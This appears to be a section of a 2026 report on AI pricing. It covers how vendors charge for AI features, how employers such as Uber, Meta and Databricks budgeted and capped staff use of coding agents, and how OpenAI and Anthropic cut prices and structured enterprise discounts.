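Companies that sell business software with AI features have a milder version of Cursor's problem, because their customers are also paying for the rest of the software. These companies have tried charging by several different units.

Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, in 2023 at a flat price of $30 per user a month for businesses. At that price, Microsoft would keep $25 from an employee who costs $5 a month to serve and lose $10 on one who costs $40. Most office workers ask questions one at a time, so a flat price is safer for Copilot than for a coding agent.

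Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, introduced credits for its AI agents in May 2025. It charged $500 for 100,000 credits and counted a standard action, such as updating a customer's record, as 20 credits, or ten cents. Salesforce bears the risk that an action uses many tokens, as GitHub did with Copilot's old premium requests. At Opus 5.5's list prices, an action that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 costs five cents in tokens. If it reads 30,000 tokens, it costs 13 cents, and Salesforce would lose money on it if it paid list prices. GitHub's credits avoid this problem because they are based on the number of tokens used.

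Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges by the completed task. It launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each customer question that Fin resolved, and nothing for the ones it did not. Intercom therefore pays for failed attempts:

break-even success rate = cost per conversation ÷ price per resolved conversation

If each conversation costs 30 cents to serve, Intercom breaks even when Fin resolves 30% of conversations. At a 60% success rate, Intercom keeps about half its revenue after serving costs, and at 70% it keeps 57%. A better model can therefore raise the margin even if the model costs a little more to run. A seller that charges by credits gets paid for failures too, so it has less reason to prevent them.

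Cursor provides the clearest reported evidence that the unit of sale affects margins. It sold much the same product to individuals and companies, but according to Dotan, the contracts that combined a per-seat fee with usage charges had far better margins than the flat subscriptions.

### Setting a price before use is known

An enterprise that adds a model to its own product has to set a price before it knows who its heavy users will be. Suppose it expects 100 customers, of whom 90 will use $5 of tokens a month and ten will use $150. The average is $19.50, so a flat price of $20 would barely cover the tokens. A 70% gross margin, at the low end for software, would require a price of $65, which is 13 times the token cost of most customers.

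The enterprise could instead charge $20, include $15 of tokens, and sell further tokens at a 25% markup. If its forecast is wrong and there are 20 heavy users, the two pricing plans have very different results.

| | Monthly profit with 10 heavy users | Monthly profit with 20 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $20 | $50 | −$1,400 |
| $20 with $15 of tokens included, then metered | $1,738 | $1,975 |

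These figures don't account for users who would leave or use less because of the meter. Some heavy users would, but the company loses $130 a month on each of them at a flat $20, so it can tolerate some of them leaving.

A trial with a few customers helps set the allowance, but it has to include long agent jobs and repeated runs. Agents' costs vary so much between runs that the average from a small trial can be badly wrong.

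The company also has to decide how to measure its allowance. Cursor promised $20 of outside models at API prices, so when a supplier cut its prices, subscribers got more tokens and Cursor saved nothing. With Auto and Composer, Cursor could switch to a cheaper model and keep the difference. An enterprise that sells completed tasks or its own credits can do the same, but it also bears the cost if its supplier raises prices or a new model uses more tokens for the same work. It can limit that risk by keeping the right to change its credit rates at each renewal and testing a second model before it needs one.

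## Uber and other employers: budgets and caps on staff use

An employer that buys coding agents for its staff also has to set a budget before it knows who the heavy users will be. Uber became the best-known example of budgeting too little when it spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April.

### Uber from encouragement to a cap

Willison (2026) points out that Uber set that budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber then encouraged staff to use the agents, particularly Claude Code, as much as possible. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes leaderboards that ranked individual engineers by use, while *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes one that ranked teams. The difference matters because an engineer can climb a personal ranking by leaving agents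 running overnight but gains much less from raising a team's total.

In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". By then, Uber's in-house agent was writing about 1,800 code changes a week entirely by itself, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026).

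The size of the budget is not public. Angelo reports that Uber spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter, nearly 17% (about $138 million) more than a year earlier. If AI tools had caused that whole increase, they would have made up about 15% of the quarter's research and development costs, but the true share was probably much smaller.

In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not connect the rising use of AI to more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. That month, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that agents had written about 10% of the company's code, and Uber announced that it would hire more slowly than planned because of the benefits of AI. These statements are compatible, because Uber could be doing the same work with fewer new engineers without producing more features.

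Uber's cap became public in early June. A spokesperson confirmed to Lung (2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*) that each employee could spend up to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool. Staff could track their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap. The spokesperson called the policy a way to "responsibly encourage" the use of agents.

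Uber confirmed the overspent budget, the cap and the doubt about features. It is less clear whether the cap came before or after Macdonald's remarks. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, writes that Uber imposed it soon afterwards, but Lung reports that Uber had introduced the limits "in recent months", so some may have come before the remarks.

The cap was generous by most companies' standards. An engineer who used two tools could spend $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. Claude Code use averages $150 to $250 a month per developer, and only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *TokenBudgeting*, a SemiAnalysis study of employers' budgets (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). Uber's cap is about $71 per working day for each tool. At a company with average use, it would affect only a small minority of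 users, who could get another $1,500 a month by using a second tool.

### How Uber's costs levelled off

By August, Naga was announcing the end of the "so-called tokenmaxxing era", a slang term for using as many tokens as possible. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that costs had come under control because Uber treated efficiency as an engineering problem, and not because it had restricted access. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, explains the method, which starts from a formula:

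spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one exchange between the engineer and the agent, and a request is one call to the model. A cap mainly discourages people from starting sessions. Uber wanted the number of users and sessions to keep growing, so it worked on the other four terms.

Some of the savings came from settings that most engineers would never think to change. Uber's agents often start subagents, which each carry out one well-defined task. Making a cheaper model the default for subagents had more effect than any other default. Uber also set reasoning effort to medium and compressed a conversation's history when it reached 400,000 tokens.

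Engineers often left a session idle for more than five minutes, after which the stored history expired and the model had to process it again at full price. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice that ordinary price. At Opus 5.5's rates, a 100,000-token history with one ten-minute pause costs $1.00 with five-minute storage and $0.82 with one-hour storage. With two such pauses, it costs $1.50 with five-minute storage and $0.84 with one-hour storage.

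Other savings came from keeping useless text away from the model. In one of Medisetty's tests, an agent fetched 50 rows from a wide database table. When the whole response passed through the model, the query used 1.43 million tokens, which would cost $5.73 at Opus 5.5's price for fresh input. When a script fetched the rows and returned a summary, the query used 900 tokens, which would cost less than half a cent. With only a spending cap, the engineer would have known that money was running out but not why.

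From February to August, Uber's weekly AI users increased sevenfold and their agents' requests rose 9.4-fold. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell 34% from its peak, and the cost per session fell 52% from its peak in June. Medisetty writes that total spending has been roughly stable since April.

Uber's overall AI costs rose between February and August, according to the description of Medisetty's chart, although the headline of Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) suggests that the total bill fell. The 52% drop was in the cost per session.

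The falling cost per request also cannot by itself explain the stable bill. If requests had grown 9.4-fold while each became 34% cheaper, spending would still have risen about sixfold. So either much of the growth in requests must have come before April, or switching to cheaper models must have saved much more.

Uber kept control of spending. Medisetty describes one allowance shared across all interactive tools instead of separate budgets, so engineers can't get around a limit by opening a second tool. Alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending warn them before they run out, and they need a manager's approval to move to a higher allowance.

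### Rankings at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a dashboard, "Claudeconomics", that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users. Huang and colleagues report that staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to use up tokens. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion. That person's tokens would have cost about $140,000 if all of them had been cached input to Claude Opus 4.6, at about $0.50 per million. The dashboard closed two days after its figures appeared in the press.

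Landymore reports that Meta also considered AI use in performance reviews. That gave even employees who did not care about the ranking a reason to use more tokens.

Amazon engineers deployed agents to climb internal leaderboards, and in May the company told staff to stop using "AI just for the sake of using AI", according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Amazon later scrapped the leaderboard.

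Ranking staff by how many tokens they use rewards waste, because tokens cost money. An engineer who spends $20 on tokens to fix a bug ranks above one who fixes the same bug for $2. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that software companies had once made a similar mistake by judging programmers by lines of code. A company that wants reluctant staff to try agents could instead count the days on which they use one, which would give nobody a reason to leave agents running.

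### Limits at Walmart, AT&T, Microsoft and Databricks

Walmart capped the number of tokens employees could use on Code Puppy, its in-house coding agent. Suresh Kumar, Walmart's global chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that use had "really skyrocketed" and that staff now had to identify the right tool for each task.

AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, as The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reported in mid-June. GitHub had begun charging for Copilot by the token about two weeks earlier, which may have prompted the decision.

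Microsoft found that some of its engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month on Claude Code. Angelo cites a report by The Verge that the company began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moving engineers to a version of Copilot. Microsoft owns Copilot, so it had a reason to switch even if doing so saved no money. Larridin, a software vendor, reports that Microsoft also gives its divisions token budgets.

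According to the company's own account, *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend* by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, every engineer at Databricks, which sells data and AI software, started with a default monthly limit and had to request an increase after reaching it. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached the limit each month. In June, The Next Web quoted one of the company's engineering leaders as saying that engineers' AI budget was still unlimited. The default limits contradict that claim, or at least qualify it, though "unlimited" may have meant that anyone could get more by asking.

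Databricks later replaced this system with two limits. The monthly limit is high enough that a typical engineer never reaches it, and raising it requires a manager's approval. A much smaller daily limit catches accidents, such as a faulty script that starts a hundred agents. Engineers can raise it themselves by clicking a button to confirm that they meant to spend the money. At any moment, the most an engineer can have spent this month is:

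limit = the smaller of (spending confirmed so far + one daily increment) and the monthly maximum

An engineer might have a monthly maximum of $2,000 and a daily increment of $150. Ordinary use of $95 a working day would never trigger either limit. A script that spends $100 an hour would stop after an hour and a half unless someone confirmed the spending. With only the monthly limit, it could run for 20 hours and use up the month's budget. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports that some Databricks customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in one month.

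Some employers were reacting more to new prices than to changes in how their staff worked. Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, told the Financial Times that its spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic switched it to token-based billing in May. Its employees can hardly have changed how they worked overnight, so the old plan must have cost about a seventh, or 14%, of API prices. Workato's chief information officer concluded that AI vendors had been subsidising its use. But serving costs are probably 15% to 25% of list price, so Anthropic may have come close to breaking even on the old plan.

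### How common caps are

Huang and colleagues talked to more than 50 companies that buy AI, by phone, on Slack and at a Databricks conference. Most capped staff use, but there was no standard amount.

| Employer | Monthly limit per person |
|---|---|
| Travel-technology company | $200 for most staff, up to tens of thousands for some |
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 |
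| Cybersecurity company | $800 for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |

These limits differ in strictness as well as size. At the cybersecurity company, employees who pass the limit have to talk with a manager but keep their access. When the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 limit, some heavy users spent it all in four days and at first had no way to ask for more.

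A default limit can understate spending when some employees have much higher limits. The travel company has 1,500 employees and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. If every employee used the default $200 a month, the company would spend $3.6 million a year. At least $6 million must come from people with raised limits.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the stories about Meta and Uber are overstated, because those companies had poor incentives and lax oversight that the study did not find elsewhere. They also see no serious risk to AI budgets in the second half of 2026. Their evidence supports the point about incentives better than the forecast, because companies that attend an AI conference are probably keener on AI than most. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts of AI spending. The study found caps at most of the companies, so the headlines were right that employers had begun to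 limit use.

Interviews from earlier in the year show fewer restrictions. In the spring, Gergely talked to developers at 15 businesses for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. About half of the businesses had decided to let spending rise while they tried to measure its effects. One healthcare company kept a leaderboard and wanted its engineers to spend more. A games studio had not introduced Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive.

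A finance company with about 2,000 employees had planned a strict limit of $100 per user, but staff used it up in three to five working days. At that rate they would have spent roughly $420 to $700 a month. The company's head of AI blamed the choice of model, saying that many developers picked the most expensive one without realising it was only slightly better than Sonnet for their work.

These interviews show how people react, but 15 businesses are too few to show how common a reaction is. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, analyses anonymised spending by more than 70,000 American businesses. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median business spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI (about $136 a year), while the top 1% spent $7,449 (almost $90,000 a year).

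The $90,000 figure is the median among the top 1% of companies, with each company's spending averaged over all its employees, so it does not measure how much any one person used. TechInformed reports that Ramp counts API tokens and rented chips as well as subscriptions. Many of the top companies are technology startups, and some must be buying tokens to run products for their own customers. Their spending is therefore not comparable with Uber's $1,500 cap, which covers only coding tools for staff.

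Ramp's customers also adopt technology earlier than most companies, but a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) gives a similar picture of the typical company. More than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in all of 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800.

Kharazian (2026) calculates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, so a typical company has little AI spending to cap. Large companies can still face a large bill from modest use by each employee. A Bain consultant quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer gave the example of 20,000 developers each using $200 a month, or $48 million a year. IDC found that only one in five chief executives had given AI its own budget line, so many companies have no obvious place in their budgets for such a sum.

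### When a uniform cap blocks useful work

A company with ten engineers might give each of them $500 a month to spend on AI agents. Nine would use $200 each. The tenth is replacing an old billing system and would use $2,000. Every dollar spent on tokens saves the company $3 of engineers' time.

With the cap, the nine engineers spend $1,800 in total, and the tenth spends $500 before the agents stop. The company has $2,700 of its $5,000 budget left, but the tenth engineer cannot use any of it. The blocked work would have cost $1,500 and saved $4,500, so the cap costs the company $3,000.

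The result changes if the tenth engineer is running pointless jobs to climb a leaderboard. The table shows the company's monthly gain in both cases, after token costs.

| Rule | The tenth engineer's work is useful | The tenth engineer wastes the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, or a shared budget of $5,000 | $7,600 | $1,600 |
| $500 each, with no exceptions | $4,600 | $3,100 |
| $500 each, then a manager decides | $7,600 | $3,100 |

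The last row assumes a manager who always decides correctly and takes no time. Real managers make mistakes and need time to decide, but half an hour of their time is worthwhile when $1,500 is at stake.

Whether a strict cap pays depends on how much of the blocked spending is waste. If v is the value of a dollar's worth of useful tokens, then:

break-even share of waste = (v − 1) ÷ v

If each dollar of tokens that isn't wasted produces $3 of value, a cap leaves a company better off only when at least two-thirds of the spending it blocks would have been wasted. If the value is only $1.25, the threshold falls to one-fifth. Macdonald's complaint was, in effect, that Uber did not know this value. Without knowing it, a company can use a cap to stay within its budget but cannot tell whether the cap makes it better off.

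If serving costs are 15% to 25% of list price, the blocked $1,500 of work would have cost Anthropic $225 to $375 to serve. Employers who cap use are therefore responding to the vendor's price, and only indirectly to its costs.

Employees also find ways around caps. Companies with Microsoft 365 have a basic Copilot chatbot, and using it does not count against employees' token budgets. Huang and colleagues report that some staff draft and condense their ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. This saves their employer money, but Microsoft has to serve more chats for the same subscription.

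### Shared budgets, internal charges and defaults

A shared team budget, like Copilot's pool of credits, lets heavy users draw on what others leave unused. The finance company with the $100 limit was negotiating one with Cursor. With a shared budget, though, each person bears only a small part of the cost of their own use. In a team of ten, an engineer who wastes $100 reduces each person's share by $10. A team leader can correct this by checking what each person spends, which is easier in a team of ten than in a division of a thousand.

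Charging AI to a department or project puts the cost in the same accounts as the benefit. One large American airline sets aside part of each project's expected revenue for expenses, and that money now has to cover tokens as well as travel and contractors. Project managers there have a good reason to ask whether an agent is cheaper than a contractor. Work that brings in no revenue, such as maintaining old software, could end up with too little money for AI.

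The consulting firm Accenture introduced a version of this in October. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the company would centrally fund $29 of Claude use per person a month. Anything above that needed authorisation and had to go on a project's budget. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its approach.

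At Opus 5.5's prices, $29 pays for about 18 of the 50-step coding jobs described at the start of the report. That is enough to try an agent but not to rely on one. Consultants with a paying client can charge any further use to the project, but those who are learning or between projects may not have that option.

Requiring approval for expensive models is narrower than capping all use. The aerospace manufacturer instead turned off Opus 4.8 and fast mode. Approval takes staff time, so it suits requests for large amounts better than small ones. If each request at Databricks had taken half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, 1,000 requests a month would have cost $50,000.

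Making a cheaper model the default needs no approval, and anyone who wants the better model can still choose it. One software company in Gergely's interviews cut its costs by 30% by changing its default model. At another, with more than 10,000 employees, the coding tool resets to Sonnet each time it starts, so developers who prefer Opus have to select it again.

A cheaper model may make mistakes that take people time to fix. An online retailer with about 2,000 developers banned any model weaker than Opus 4.7 for coding, because one small error in live software could cause hours of work. The ban is reasonable when labour is expensive. If a cheaper model saves $1 on a job and an engineer costs $100 an hour, 36 seconds of extra work cancel out the saving. The cheaper model is an easy choice for a summary that nobody will check closely.

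### Have caps cut waste or useful work?

No published study seems to have compared similar teams with and without a cap. The evidence since late summer consists of spending totals, opinion, and before-and-after figures from companies that changed several things at once.

Uber's figures are the most detailed, but it changed models, default settings, caching, tools and spending rules between February and August, so nobody can tell from the totals what the cap contributed. The figures show that waste was common. A sample dashboard in Medisetty's account lists possible savings of $1,214 (29%) on $4,162 of spending. Most of the waste it describes comes from poor settings and habits, such as expired caches and the use of Opus for simple jobs, which engineers could fix without giving up any useful work.

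AT&T reported large savings from routing, which automatically sends each task to a suitable model. A later issue of Gergely's newsletter quotes a report that the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. The newsletter also claims that AT&T cut its whole AI bill by 56%, but the quoted report does not support this.

Databricks claims that its engineers "stopped rationing" after it replaced its single monthly limit. This suggests that the old limit had discouraged ordinary work as well as waste. But Databricks gives no figures for how much work the old limit had held back, and it sells the software that enforces the new limits.

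The same caution applies to *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues), another Databricks account, which draws on conversations with Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. All four companies treated cutting people off as a last resort. They worried that some of their heaviest users were also their most productive, and that a strict cap would hold those people back. When an engineer reached a limit, several preferred to switch that person to a cheaper model. An informal survey in the account found that the largest savings came from cheaper models and routing.

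In Ramp's data, spending by the heaviest users fell only briefly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of companies fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Summer holidays, lower prices and company-wide defaults that favoured cheaper models could all have contributed. By October, Kharazian put the figure at $10,200. Engineering teams, however, were spending less than at their summer peak while using more AI. These totals cannot separate the effect of caps from that of price cuts.

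*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026) argues against rationing staff use of AI at all, because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. That may be true of a company whose staff are still learning what agents can do, but the argument is weaker for one that overspends every quarter. A company that falls behind can also catch up later with better and cheaper models.

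An employer could test this by choosing half of its teams at random, giving them a strict cap, and showing the other half their spending without limiting it. After three months it could compare each group's token bills and finished work. The hard part is measuring the work. For agents that run without an engineer, Uber already tracks the cost of each accepted code change and how often engineers have to undo one. Those figures would show whether a cap made code more expensive or less reliable, but not whether the accepted changes produced features that customers want.

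## The 2026 price cuts and enterprise discount contracts

While employers were working out how to limit their staff's AI use, OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of most of their models. They also offered large customers private discounts, so many companies paid less than list price.

### List prices from June to November

The table gives list prices per million tokens for fresh input, output and cached input, in that order. Woolf (2026) compiled most of them in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The November prices for OpenAI's models come from Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The last column applies the prices to the 50-step coding job described earlier, with the same number of tokens each time. Both vendors charge 1.25 times the input price to store text for reuse.

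| Date | Change | Old price | New price | Cost of the 50-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.57 → $0.11 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 / $0.25 | $2 / $12 / $0.20 | $1.42 → $1.14 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | No change | $1.09 |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2.85 → $2.18 |
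| 1 September | Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $5.44 → $3.31 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $2.72 → $1.61 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2.18 → $1.09 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna follows GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.11 → $0.05 |
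| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $1.09 → $0.80 |
| November | Fable 5.2 follows Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $3.31 → $2.65 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra follows GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1 | $8 / $40 / $0.40 | $5.44 → $3.22 |

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June at a price it described as temporary and later kept that price, so customers avoided a rise but did not get a cut.

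The price of cached input affects the cost of running agents more than the headline prices do. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for fresh input and output, but the 50-step coding job became 39% cheaper because Anthropic cut the price of rereading cached text by 75%. Woolf estimates that coding agents became 70% to 75% cheaper to run, based on cached text making up 96% to 99% of their cost. That 96% to 99% range fits cached text's share of tokens better than its share of cost. In the 50-step job, cached text is 96% of the tokens but only 52% of the cost at Fable 5's prices. The saving would be closer to Woolf's estimate in longer sessions.

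The saving from Opus 5.5 depends on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less than on Opus 5, partly because the newer model uses fewer tokens. The coding job gets 41% cheaper from the new prices alone. A company that sends short, unrelated questions saves only 20% per token.

### Were the models cheaper to serve?

Both vendors said they were passing on savings from greater efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the July cuts, gives some figures. Under human direction, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving by 20%. The model also designed and ran experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If the two gains are separate, together they would lower the cost by about 30%.

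That would be enough to explain Terra's 20% cut but not Luna's 80% cut. Luna had been on sale for only three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI also left Sol's price alone that day, although better serving software should make every model cheaper to serve. OpenAI cut Sol's price in August through a promotion lasting at least until 21 November, but a permanent fall in serving costs would not normally require a temporary price.

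The evidence that serving costs fell is stronger for the September models. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the two models' prices were permanent. Anthropic, quoted by Woolf, said Opus 5.5 was priced lower because it needs less computing power than Opus 5. Anthropic didn't say how much less, so outsiders can't tell whether the cost fell by as much as the price.

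### Margins wide enough to cut

Anthropic and OpenAI could have lowered prices even if serving costs had stayed the same. The cost of doing so depends on how much more customers buy. If serving costs a share c of the old price, and the vendor cuts the price by a share d, its profit after serving costs stays the same only if use rises to this multiple of its old level:

required use = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − d − c)

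| Price cut | Serving costs 15% of the old price | Serving costs 25% of the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 17 times | The vendor loses money on every token |

An 80% cut therefore makes sense only if the launch price was far above cost, or if OpenAI was willing to lose money on Luna. GPT-6 Luna later went on sale at a tenth of GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price for input and a twelfth for output. If the two models cost about the same to serve and OpenAI makes money on the newer one, the older one's margin at launch was more than 90%.

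Wide margins made these cuts affordable but do not explain their timing. Anthropic already had an 85% gross margin in the first half of the year, but it released Opus 5 in July at the same price as Opus 4.8.

### Rivals and open-weight models

The timing better fits rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 and matched its prices for fresh input and output. GPT-6 Sol came out within hours of Opus 5.5 and matched Sonnet 5's prices for fresh input, cached input and output. A week later, OpenAI halved the cached input price with GPT-6.1 Sol, to 5% of the fresh input price, the ratio Anthropic had just set for Opus 5.5. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 at $8 for fresh input and $40 for output.

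Two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one probably based its prices on the other's. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calls this a price war that reduces both companies' ability to profit.

Some commentators connect the price war to the companies' share sales. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) notes that both companies needed to convince investors that their businesses were sustainable. But a company selling shares has reason to raise prices, because investors like margins, and also to cut them, because investors like growth. Anthropic also offered larger discounts around the time it completed its sale in November, so the pressure to cut prices did not end with the sale.

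Competition from open-weight models helps explain why some cuts were much deeper than others. In July, OpenAI published a chart comparing models' quality with their cost per task. Woolf points out that, at its original price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

By September, OpenAI had undercut DeepSeek's small model. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. In Franzen's price list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak times. Its predecessor had cost $0.14 and $0.28 in April, so DeepSeek's prices had risen while OpenAI's fell.

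Open models had less effect on the prices of the most expensive models. Between June and November, the list price for output fell by 20% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, but by 92% from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna. This is what one would expect if open models can replace a cheap model for summarising documents but not yet an expensive one for difficult work. Nishball and colleagues made a similar argument about Kimi and Opus in the spring.

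Luna's first cut is therefore mostly a pricing decision. A wide margin made it possible, and cheap open models prompted it. Lower serving costs probably contributed more to Opus 5.5's price, but competition with OpenAI gave Anthropic a reason to pass the savings on.

### When a discount runs out

Large customers usually get discounts by committing to spend a fixed sum, typically over a year. Parekh, citing The Information, puts the usual discount at about 15%, based on what managers at three software companies said. More than 1,000 businesses each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the 12 months to June, and more than 100 of those spent over $10 million.

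Vendors differ in how long they continue a discount after the customer has spent the money it committed. Anthropic ends the discount immediately, so the customer has to sign a new agreement or pay more for each token. OpenAI continues it for the rest of the calendar month and one more month while the two sides negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue it until the contract ends, according to NPI Financial, a firm that helps large companies negotiate software purchases.

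Suppose a company commits to spending $10.2 million from January to December at a 15% discount. That buys tokens with a list price of $12 million, or $1 million a month. If its engineers adopt coding agents and use $1.5 million a month at list price, the money runs out at the end of August.

When the 15% discount ends, the company pays full list price, which is almost 18% more per token. Its monthly bill for the same use rises from $1.275 million to $1.5 million.

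| Terms after the money runs out | September to December | Whole year | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount ends at once, as at Anthropic | $6.00 million | $16.20 million | 10% |
| Discount lasts one more month, as at OpenAI | $5.78 million | $15.98 million | 11% |
| Discount lasts all year, as at the cloud companies | $5.10 million | $15.30 million | 15% |

OpenAI's extra month saves this company only $225,000, or a little over 1% of its yearly bill. The extra time to negotiate is probably worth more, because the company can get competing offers without paying list price while it waits. An Anthropic customer has to negotiate in a hurry. One software buyer told The Information, "The second you hit the cap, you get phone calls and emails."

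Anthropic's policy is unusual because companies that buy more than they promised normally get a better price, not a worse one. One explanation is that when chips are short, Anthropic has little reason to sell unlimited extra tokens at a discount, since it could use the same chips to serve other customers at list price. The policy also encourages customers to make larger commitments, which help Anthropic plan how much computing to buy. Parekh suggests Anthropic also wanted to protect its margins before the share sale.

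### Committing too much

A company can avoid the higher price by committing to more at the start, but then it might pay for tokens it doesn't use:

break-even utilisation = 1 − discount

With a 15% discount, a customer pays less than it would by buying tokens at list price as needed only if it uses more than 85% of the tokens it has committed to buy. With a 30% discount, the threshold falls to 70%.

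Price cuts make it easier to commit to spending too much. Suppose a company with the same $10.2 million contract uses as much as it planned, but a new model makes its work 40% cheaper from September. Over the year it needs tokens with a list price of $10.4 million, which would cost $8.84 million after the discount. If it must still pay the full $10.2 million, its effective discount falls from 15% to about 2%.

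It would need another $1.6 million of work at list price to use up its commitment. A buyer who expects more price cuts should therefore prefer a short contract, or one that lets unspent money carry over. The Information's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* describes large customers renegotiating their annual contracts this autumn, with some resisting the usual pressure to commit to more.

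### Customers who moved to OpenAI

Several companies that had bought mostly from Anthropic moved work to OpenAI between the spring and October. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work for hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a maker of human-resources software, and OpenAI's did 16%. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, OpenAI's share has since risen to 52% and Anthropic's has fallen to 18%. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to reduce costs and found OpenAI cheaper.

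Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them to an AI, had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic refused to renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending there. Changing the code took hours, and moving its products took a few days.

DataCamp, which teaches data skills online, was offered 40% off OpenAI's models if it used Codex instead of Claude Code. Its chief executive thought that using the models in DataCamp's own product could save 80% to 90%. A 40% discount alone cannot save that much, so he must also have expected to use a cheaper model or fewer tokens.

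OpenAI also attracted customers in ways that do not appear in its price list:

- CodeRabbit, which sells automated code reviews and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic six months earlier and now buys mostly from OpenAI.
- Atomicwork, which automates IT support, trains new engineers on Codex because of free credits from OpenAI and one of its investors. It expects to spend almost $300,000 on Codex this year but still about $2 million on Claude Code.
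- An American bank doubled its ChatGPT seats to 500 without paying more than the roughly $40,000 a year it paid before. That is less than $7 a month for each seat.

One startup also got help from OpenAI engineers in a shared chat channel, so price was not the only difference between the vendors. Reporters found these companies while looking for customers who had switched, so the examples do not show how many customers stayed. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter.

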